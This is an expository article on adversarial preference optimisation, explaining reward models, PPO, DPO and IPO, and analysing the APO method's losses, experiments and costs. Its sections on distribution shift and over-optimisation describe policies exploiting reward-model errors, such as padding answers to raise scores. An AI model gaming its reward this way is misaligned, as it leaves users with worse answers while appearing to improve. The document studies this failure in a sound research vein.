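# Adversarial preference optimisation: training a reward model against the language model it judges, and how this combines with PPO, DPO and IPO

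## How PPO, DPO and IPO train a model on preferences, and where a fixed reward model fails

Adversarial preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on human preferences. Such training commonly uses a reward model, a second model that scores the language model's answers. The usual procedure trains the reward model once and then keeps it fixed, whereas adversarial methods keep training it against the language model while the language model trains. The best-known of these methods is APO. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), by Cheng and colleagues, presents it as an addition to established methods such as PPO and DPO.

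The policy, written $\pi$, is the language model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually taken after supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good answer themselves, so the training data consists of pairs of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller picks the one they prefer. The dataset stores the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ ($w$ for winning, $l$ for losing).

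A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The reward model $r_\phi$ is typically the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

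$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A pair that the reward model orders correctly by a margin of 3 contributes about 0.05 to this loss, and a pair that it orders wrongly by the same margin contributes about 3. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt does not change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this property. The loss includes only the answers in the dataset, so the scores of all other answers depend on how well the reward model generalises.

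### PPO and the KL-penalised objective

With a reward model in hand, one could simply train the policy to score as high as possible. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

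A language model chooses words one at a time from a discrete list, so gradients cannot flow from the score back through the text to the policy. The standard approach therefore uses reinforcement learning, specifically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. In each round, the current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The training program subtracts $\beta(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each score. Another network, the value model, predicts the score, and the update raises the probability of answers that score above the prediction and lowers that of the others. PPO also limits how much a change in probability can count within a round, so that a single batch does not move the policy far.

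PPO has a reputation for instability and requires running several large networks at once. More importantly for this topic, it always trains on the policy's latest answers, so it constantly needs scores for text that no labeller has seen.

### DPO: the same objective without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. For a reward function $r$, define the policy

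$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A few lines of algebra turn the objective, for a given prompt, into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big).$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi_r$. So the best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its score. At $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point lead in reward for answer A over answer B multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^2$, or about seven.

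Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it runs over every possible text. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry loss needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Writing the policy in training in place of $\pi_r$ gives the DPO loss:

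$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by $\beta$ times the policy's log-probability ratio. Gradient descent can minimise it on a fixed dataset, without sampling. Each step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, giving most weight to pairs that the implicit score orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. With it, they reported results at least as good as PPO's in controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

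*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) distinguishes two approximations in the PPO pipeline. One converts pairwise choices into a single score per answer, and the other uses a reward model fitted on finite data to score new answers from the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, but it still converts choices into scores.

### ΨPO and IPO

Azar and colleagues went after that conversion in 2023. They wrote down a more general objective, ΨPO, in which a non-decreasing function $\Psi$ of the preference probability takes the place of the reward:

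$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed policy that supplies the answers to compare with. If $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ and the Bradley–Terry model holds, $\Psi$ turns the preference probability back into the score difference $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$, and the objective has the same optimum as that of PPO and DPO.

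This choice of $\Psi$ causes trouble because it goes to infinity as $q$ approaches 1. Preference datasets contain many pairs that one person has judged once, and for such a pair the observed frequency is exactly 1. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, whatever the value of $\beta$. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) describes this as overfitting to the preference data while ignoring the KL term. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds that, in practice, a separately fitted reward model acts as a regulariser, and that without one DPO can drift towards a policy that always gives the same answer.

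Identity preference optimisation (IPO) takes $\Psi(q) = q$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the most that any answer can gain is bounded, and the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]\Big).$$

On a dataset of pairs the corresponding loss is a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

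Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, put the contrast compactly: both losses fit the gap between two log-ratios to a target, and the target is infinite in DPO and finite in IPO. A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose that many people judge one pair, that a share $p$ of them prefer the same answer, and that the policy can fit this pair in isolation. The DPO loss is then lowest at a gap of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and the IPO loss at a gap of $\frac{2p-1}{2\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$:

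| Share preferring the answer | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

The same $\beta$ restrains the policy by different amounts in the two losses, so how the values change down each column is more informative than their size. Moving from 99% to 100% agreement hardly matters in IPO but removes every limit in DPO. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a synthetic test, with a handful of possible answers, in which DPO was prone to this kind of overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

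IPO trains the policy to raise the log-ratio between the preferred and rejected answers by a fixed margin, $\frac{1}{2\beta}$, over the reference policy's. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference policy favours the rejected answer by more than this margin, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours it. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the IPO loss, like DPO's, constrains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If both probabilities fell a hundredfold, the loss would not change, and the freed probability would go to answers that nobody has compared.

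### Distribution shift and over-optimisation

A fixed reward model is trained only on answers that the early model wrote. As training changes the policy, it begins to write answers that are rare in the preference data or absent from it, which is called distribution shift. The reward model's scores become less reliable, and the errors do not average out, because optimisation favours whatever the reward model overrates. For example, if longer answers in the data tended to be better, the reward model may have learned to treat length as a sign of quality, and a policy that pads its answers will get a higher score without improving them.

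Over-optimisation is the result: the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality that it stands for stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made it measurable by replacing the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model. Smaller proxy reward models learned from its labels, and the experimenters optimised against a proxy and checked the outcome with the gold model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

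$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the proxy's size and data. The curve climbs, peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then descends. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the same course in PPO training, with early gains followed by a decline into redundant or overcautious answers. They regard the KL penalty as an effective brake, though one that also holds back useful changes.

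Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, and the fit was good. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this dependence in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts while keeping 300 pairs per prompt. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers from a fixed policy. They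 then used the proxy to select the best of $N$ answers and recorded the highest average gold score across values of $N$.

The peak grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variance, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for linear growth. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two logarithmic forms for that proxy. Both imply steeply diminishing returns. A five-hundredfold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

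Aouad and colleagues also derive a bound for an idealised case in which the gold scores of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_R$. The average gain over the reference policy is then at most

$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use up and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While $K$ is the smaller quantity, moving further from the reference policy can pay. Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the data, more optimisation cannot raise the bound, and the policy risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They conclude that the KL budget should grow only like $\log M$.

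These results come from selecting or reweighting sampled answers, and a PPO run might behave differently. The theory also assumes that the experimenters choose the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when experimenters choose pairs adaptively, but the usual remedy for distribution shift is to collect new comparisons during training.

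### New labels and what they cost

The remedy is to pause training from time to time, have the current policy write new pairs of answers, have people label them, and continue training on the new data. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and IPO on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, comparing training on a fixed set of pairs with training on pairs freshly sampled and labelled at every step. The total number of labels was the same. On summaries of Reddit posts, fresh pairs raised the share of outputs that beat a human-written summary from 72.0% to 77.2% for DPO and from 68.5% to 83.7% for IPO. A reward model both labelled the pairs and judged the outputs, so these figures show that fresh labels help a policy produce outputs that its labeller prefers, but not how much human readers would notice the difference.

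Xu and colleagues had reason to use a stand-in for human annotators, because their summarisation runs took 625 steps and people can't be brought in to label at every step. They therefore also tried a single additional round of labelling, together with a change to the reference policy, and reached 80.2% on the summaries.

Labels from another language model cost less than human labels, but Xia and colleagues collect evidence that such judges favour longer answers, answers from models like themselves, and whichever answer comes first. Mixing a few human labels into a mass of AI labels does not in general correct the bias. Adversarial methods such as APO are meant to update the reward model as the policy changes, without anyone labelling the policy's new answers.

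### The min-max game

The idea descends from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 for producing realistic data such as images. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into samples, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an item is real. Both train on one quantity, in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{u\sim P_{\text{data}}}[\log D(u)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

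Updates to $D$ make it better at separating real items from generated ones, and updates to $G$ make them harder to separate. When the discriminator is optimal, training the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between the real and generated distributions. A later variant, the Wasserstein GAN, replaces the probability with an unbounded score $f$, like the score a reward model produces, and replaces the two logarithms with a difference of average scores, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{G}[f]$. It also limits how steeply $f$ can change, and it trains more stably.

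Ho and Ermon carried the game over to behaviour in 2016, in generative adversarial imitation learning. The learner has recordings of an expert acting in various situations and no reward function. A discriminator looks at a state $s$ and an action $a$ and estimates whether the action came from the learner's policy $\pi$ or from the expert's policy $\pi_E$:

$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

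In this version, $D$ is high for the learner's actions, so the policy improves by lowering $D$. $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, and the last term rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. The discriminator serves as the reward function and changes whenever the policy does. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action.

In the methods covered from here on, the adversary either is the reward model or chooses the reward function. Other games with similar names use different adversaries. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trains a second language model to write prompts on which the policy earns a low reward, while the reward model stays fixed. In *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose title is easy to confuse with APO's, an attacker rewrites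 the prompts. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), the adversary chooses how much weight to give competing objectives such as helpfulness and humour, but the reward function for each objective stays the same. In other games, policies compete with one another. A policy trained in any of these games can still exploit a flaw in whatever scores its answers, because the game doesn't correct that flaw.

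Researchers have taken four approaches to such flaws. Some train the reward model to distinguish the policy's current answers from gold answers, which are written by a human or a stronger model and assumed to be better. Others consider all the reward functions that are plausible given the preference data and optimise the policy against the one that rates it lowest. A third group attacks the reward model by searching for bad answers that it scores highly, then adds these answers to its training data. Others propose using no adversary and relying instead on new labels, penalties from outside the reward model, or a judge that stays fixed.

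## Training the reward model to separate gold answers from the policy's answers

A preference label compares two specific answers, so it loses much of its value once the policy stops producing similar ones. A gold answer can be paired with the policy's latest answer to the same prompt, even after the policy has changed, and the new pair needs no labeller as long as the gold answer is better.

APO relies on this asymmetry. The experiments in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* use 20,000 prompts with one gold answer each, and the policy writes four answers to every prompt. Each round of training therefore yields 80,000 new comparisons between gold answers and the policy's current ones, and three rounds yield 240,000 from the same gold answers. The abstract of the August 2024 version claims that the reward model can adapt to the policy's shifting distribution "without any additional annotation".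 If that is right, developers get the main benefit of relabelling without interrupting training.

### The objective and its two constraints

The method is a game over one quantity, the average score of the policy's answers minus the average score of the gold answers:

$$\min_{r_\phi}\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{gold}}}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]$$

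$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) < \eta_1, \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,Q_{r_\phi}\big) < \eta_2.$$

$P_{\text{gold}}$ is the distribution of prompts with their gold answers. $P$ is the true probability that people prefer one answer to another, and $Q_{r_\phi}$ is the reward model's prediction of it, $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y'))$. The limits $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are constants that the developer chooses.

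Suppose that gold answers score 2.0 on average and the policy's answers score 0.5, so the policy's average minus the gold average is −1.5. Training the policy increases this difference by making the policy produce answers that score above 0.5, while training the reward model decreases it by scoring gold answers higher and the policy's answers lower.

The first constraint is the usual one that keeps the policy near the reference policy, and the second keeps the reward model near human preferences. A KL divergence averages over its first argument, so the order of the arguments matters. Cheng and colleagues use opposite orders for the policy and the reward model.

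The divergence for the policy uses the reverse order, with the model being trained first. The average is then over the policy's own answers, which the training program already has, along with both models' probabilities for them. This divergence becomes large when the policy writes text that the reference policy would almost never produce. If the order were swapped, the average would be over the reference policy's answers, and the divergence would mainly penalise the policy for no longer producing some of them, including the bad ones it should drop.

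For the reward model they use the forward order, with the true distribution first. Nobody can write down $P$ as a formula, but the preference dataset consists of draws from it. Expanding the divergence shows why draws are enough:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,Q_{r_\phi}\big) = \mathbb{E}_P[\log P] - \mathbb{E}_P\big[\log Q_{r_\phi}\big].$$

The first term does not depend on the reward model. The second, with its minus sign, is the Bradley–Terry loss on the preference pairs. So the constraint amounts to ordinary reward-model training alongside the game. The reverse order would require the value of $\log P$ for each pair, which cannot be obtained from a dataset with one vote per pair.

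### One round of training

A round begins with the reward model. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt that has a gold answer, and the program pairs each of them with the gold answer, which it records as the winner. It then trains the reward model on these pairs and on the original human preference pairs, minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_{\text{gold}}) - r_\phi(x,y_\pi)\big)\big] \;+\; \beta_2\,\mathcal{L}_R,$$

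where $y_\pi$ is an answer from the current policy, $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the human pairs, and $\beta_2$ sets the weight of the human pairs relative to the adversarial ones.

The reward model then stays fixed while the policy trains. The average score of the gold answers doesn't depend on the policy, so it can be dropped, leaving the usual objective of maximising reward under a KL limit. Cheng and colleagues conclude that any existing method for that objective can train the policy in this step. In their experiments, the policy writes four answers to each of 66,000 other prompts, the reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the scored answers. The next round starts with new answers from the updated policy.

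The alternation is slow by the standards of adversarial training. In *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), the generator takes one small step after every five by the critic it trains against. In APO, the reward model and the policy each make a full pass through their data before the other is updated. Within a round, the policy therefore trains against a fixed reward model, as in the ordinary pipeline, and can exploit that model's errors until the next update. Because of the computation required, the experiments ran for only three rounds with the simplest policy update and one with the others.

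### Why the loss is not a difference of averages

As written, the objective is to maximise the average of $r_\phi(x,y_{\text{gold}}) - r_\phi(x,y_\pi)$, which has no upper limit. A reward model that already scores the gold answers higher can double this average by doubling every score, without learning anything more about quality. Each pair also keeps the same weight in the gradient, however far apart its two scores already are.

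With the Bradley–Terry loss, each pair's weight in the gradient is one minus the predicted probability that the gold answer wins. This weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when the gold answer leads by 3, so training concentrates on pairs that the reward model gets wrong or barely gets right. Cheng and colleagues say they replaced the literal objective with this loss for training stability, though they tested it too.

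They also start every round's reward model afresh from LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, instead of continuing with the previous round's reward model. The human pairs and the gold answers are the same in every round, and only the policy's answers are new. A reward model carried over from round to round trains on the same material repeatedly and can memorise it, while a fresh one makes a single pass.

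The results below measure reward models on a test set of about 4,700 human comparisons from Helpful and Harmless, a public dataset of paired replies by an AI assistant. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks the same way as the human labeller. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted preference probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
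|---|---|---|
| Round 1, full APO loss, fresh start | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| Round 1, difference of averages instead of Bradley–Terry | 63.9% | 0.067 |
| Round 1, full APO loss, continued from an earlier reward model | 64.2% | 0.057 |
| Round 1, no preference term | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| Round 3, full APO loss, fresh start | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| Round 3, full APO loss, continued | 64.2% | 0.093 |

With this many test pairs, the sampling error of each accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points, so the gaps of roughly 3 points between the full method and its variants are unlikely to be due to chance. The calibration errors show the same pattern. In the continued version, the calibration error grows each round, and Cheng and colleagues found that by the third round this reward model had overfitted and no longer improved the policy.

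However, the test pairs come from the dataset, not the policy. These figures show that the design choices make the reward model better at predicting human choices between old answers. APO is meant to keep the reward model accurate on the policy's new answers, which the test doesn't measure directly.

Starting afresh each round may also let old faults return. The new reward model trains only on the current policy's answers, so a fault that the policy showed in round one and dropped in round two is missing from the losing answers in round three. The adversarial pairs then do nothing to stop the policy from returning to it. Adding some answers from earlier rounds to each comparison set would be a safeguard, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

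### What the preference term protects

The adversarial loss treats the gold answer as the winner of every pair, while human opinion is rarely unanimous. A small example shows how the two parts of the loss settle this conflict. Take one gold answer and one policy answer, and suppose that 60% of people prefer the gold answer. Suppose also that both losses apply to this pair and that the reward model can fit it in isolation. If $q$ is the predicted probability that the gold answer wins, the total loss on the pair is

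$$-\log q \;-\; \beta_2\big[0.6\log q + 0.4\log(1-q)\big],$$

which is lowest at

$$q = \frac{1 + 0.6\,\beta_2}{1+\beta_2}.$$

This is a weighted average of the adversarial label (1) and the human frequency (0.6), with weights of 1 and $\beta_2$ respectively. The same formula applies when most people prefer the policy's answer to the supposedly better one, for example with 0.3 in place of 0.6.

| $\beta_2$ | Fitted probability when 60% prefer the gold answer | Fitted probability when 30% prefer it |
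|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 65% |
| 10 | 64% | 36% |
| 100 | 60% | 31% |

Without the preference term, the fitted probability goes to 1 and the gap in scores grows without limit. Any positive weight $\beta_2$ on that term keeps the gap finite, but a small weight can still leave the two answers in the wrong order. When the share $p$ of people who prefer the gold answer is below one half, the reward model ranks the answers correctly only if $\beta_2$ exceeds $1/(1-2p)$. That threshold is 2.5 when 30% prefer the gold answer and 10 when 45% do. The bias in the fitted probability is $(1-p)/(1+\beta_2)$, so it is largest where people most often disagree with the gold label.

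Without the Bradley–Terry replacement, the adversarial term would be the plain difference of scores, and the best fit in this example would be $q = 0.6 + 1/\beta_2$. At $\beta_2 = 10$ that gives 70% instead of 64%. At $\beta_2 \leq 2.5$ there is no finite solution, because the constant gradient of the difference always exceeds the opposing gradient from the human labels.

The code for *Adversarial Preference Optimization* gives the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 and the preference loss a weight of 1. Dividing both weights by 0.1 gives $\beta_2 = 10$, if the code averages each loss over its own pairs. If it instead averaged all the pairs together, the four adversarial pairs per prompt would lower the effective $\beta_2$ to 2.5, and the fitted probability for the 60% pair would be 71%.

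Even the smaller bias can have a large effect on the policy. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the first answer's score minus the second's. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward model that had learned the true 60% would multiply the odds of the gold answer by about 58. One that had learned 64% would multiply them by about 270, and one that had learned 80% by about a million. A policy trained to the optimum would be far more one-sided than the people whose preferences it is meant to follow.

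In practice the preference term protects less than the example suggests, because the two losses almost never apply to the same pair. The human labels cover answers from the dataset, while the adversarial pairs compare a gold answer with one the policy has just written, which no human has judged. The preference data can affect the scores of these new answers only indirectly, through parameters shared by both kinds of pair. The figures in the table are therefore closer to a best case. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that their first-round reward model was less well calibrated (error 0.033) than one trained on the human pairs alone (0.019).

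The bias favours any trait that separates gold answers from the policy's, whether or not people care about it. If a stronger model writes the gold answers and tends to use longer sentences or more lists, the adversarial loss falls when the reward model gives those habits higher scores. The bias disappears only when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the gold ones. Any answer is then equally likely to come from either source, so the adversarial loss is lowest when all answers score the same. A policy whose answers are just as good but written in a different style would still score lower.

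### How the game differs from a Wasserstein GAN

APO's objective has nearly the same form as the Wasserstein GAN's, but it lacks a limit on how steeply the score can change. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate its advantage with two parallel lines a distance $\theta$ apart. The Wasserstein distance between them is $|\theta|$, so it shrinks steadily as the lines approach each other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN minimises, is $\log 2$ at every separation except zero, so it provides no signal that a generator is getting closer.

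A theorem turns this distance into a game:

$$W(P_{\text{data}}, P_G) = \sup_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{data}}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{P_G}[f],$$

where $f$ ranges over the functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance, known as 1-Lipschitz functions. Without that limit the supremum is infinite whenever the two distributions differ, because multiplying $f$ by ten multiplies any positive gap by ten. Arjovsky and colleagues imposed the limit by clipping every weight of the scoring network to between −0.01 and 0.01, a device they themselves described as "clearly terrible". *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) showed that clipping drives the network towards overly simple functions and replaced it with a penalty on the network's gradient.

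APO's reward model has no Lipschitz bound, so its objective is not strictly a Wasserstein distance, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. A bound would be hard to define for text because it requires a sensible distance between answers. For example, adding "not" to a piece of medical advice changes only one word but should change the score a great deal.

APO uses the preference constraint instead. This constraint fixes the scale of the scores, because an answer that scores 1 point higher than another has to be preferred about 73% of the time, but only for the kinds of answers that people have compared. On the policy's new answers, the Bradley–Terry form of the loss slows the growth of the scores but sets no limit on them.

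Arjovsky and colleagues recommend training the scoring function as close to its optimum as possible, because a bounded function gives the generator a more reliable direction the better it is trained. APO's reward model lacks this bound, so training it further does not guarantee a more reliable direction for the policy. The policy step depends on how the reward model ranks the policy's answers against one another, but the adversarial pairs never contain two answers from the policy. If all four of the policy's answers to a prompt lack some obvious feature of the gold answer, the reward model can separate gold from policy by that feature alone, and its ranking of the four may be little better than before.

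### How it differs from adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning is even more similar to APO, with the expert's behaviour in place of the gold answers, but it has no equivalent of APO's preference term. Researchers often use it in robot control, where matching the expert may be the whole aim. Language model developers, however, usually want answers that people prefer, and the gold answers are only one source of evidence about those preferences.

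Cheng and colleagues removed the preference term to test imitation alone. The reward model then agreed with human labellers on 56.6% of test pairs, against 50% for guessing, and they judged it too poor to train a policy with. Training it to tell gold answers from the policy's therefore taught it little about which of two ordinary answers people prefer. The test pairs include no gold answers and none of the policy's, so the result does not show that imitation is useless as a training signal.

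There is in fact a good theoretical reason for the difference of averages in this setting. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) starts from demonstrations, which are example answers of the kind that APO uses as gold. It adjusts the reward function so that the policy trained on that reward is as likely as possible to produce the demonstrations. With the formula for the optimal policy $\pi_r$ under a KL penalty, the log-probability of a gold answer is $r(x,y_{\text{gold}})/\beta + \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{gold}}\mid x) - \log Z(x)$. Differentiating with respect to the reward model's parameters gives

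$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla r(x,y_{\text{gold}}) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla r(x,y)\big]\Big).$$

A step in this direction raises the score of the gold answer and lowers the average score of the policy's answers, as APO's objective does. The two updates are the same only if the policy is already optimal for the current reward, and it may not be after one pass through its prompts. Still, the derivation goes beyond the analogy with image generation by interpreting the adversarial step as estimating the reward function under which the gold answers would be natural choices.

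*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) takes this route with demonstrations alone, alternating between the reward model and the policy. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) uses both demonstrations and comparisons, as APO does. It argues that both carry information about what people want, so a reward model estimated from both is likely to be more accurate than one estimated from comparisons alone. It also proves a performance guarantee after a finite number of steps and reports large gains over the standard pipeline on language models and simulated robots. On this view, the preference term both restrains the adversary and supplies evidence that the gold answers lack.

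### What gold answers cost

APO needs no new labels once the gold answers exist, so "without any additional annotation" is accurate in that sense. But the standard pipeline doesn't need gold answers, and writing them is harder than labelling preferences. APO therefore replaces the labelling needed in every round with a larger amount of work at the start.

Whether that saves money depends on prices and the number of rounds. Suppose one gold answer costs as much as $c$ comparisons. Having people label one fresh pair per prompt in each of three rounds costs three comparisons per prompt, so the gold answer is cheaper only if $c$ is below 3. Having them label as many pairs as APO constructs, four per prompt in each round, costs twelve, so the gold answer is cheaper if $c$ is below 12. This second calculation is too favourable to APO, however, because people judge which answer in a fresh pair is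 better, whereas APO assumes that the gold answer is.

Cheng and colleagues reply that the gold set can be significantly smaller than the other data. This is plausible, since each gold answer produces new pairs in every round, but their experiment does not test it. They used gold answers for all 20,000 prompts in the reward model's training set, the same prompts that have human preference labels.

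GPT-4 wrote the gold answers because the budget did not allow for human writers. The experimenters assumed that its replies would be better than those of models with 7 billion parameters. Many of the prompts deliberately try to elicit harmful replies, and about 5,000 requests failed because they violated OpenAI's content rules. For these, the experimenters inserted a refusal chosen at random from a few ready-made ones. When GPT-4 refused without giving a reason, they sent the follow-up question "why?". For the last 1,700 prompts, they used the better of the two answers in the dataset.

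Up to a quarter of the gold answers may therefore be copies of a few stock paragraphs that each open with an apology. A reward model can learn to recognise them word for word, so a high score is weak evidence that a refusal is appropriate or well explained.

When a strong model writes the gold answers, getting enough of them is much less of an obstacle. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a training set of 1.25 million prompts with reference answers, built without human annotators and more than sixty times as large as the one in the APO experiments. Other work doesn't use gold answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) has the policy write a group of answers to each prompt and updates the reward model during reinforcement learning on preference pairs drawn from that group. The reward model also receives the policy's internal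 activations, which give it direct information about how the policy is changing. This procedure compares the policy's answers with one another, which APO's adversarial pairs never do. But its inputs are only prompts and existing models, so it has no outside evidence about which answer is better.

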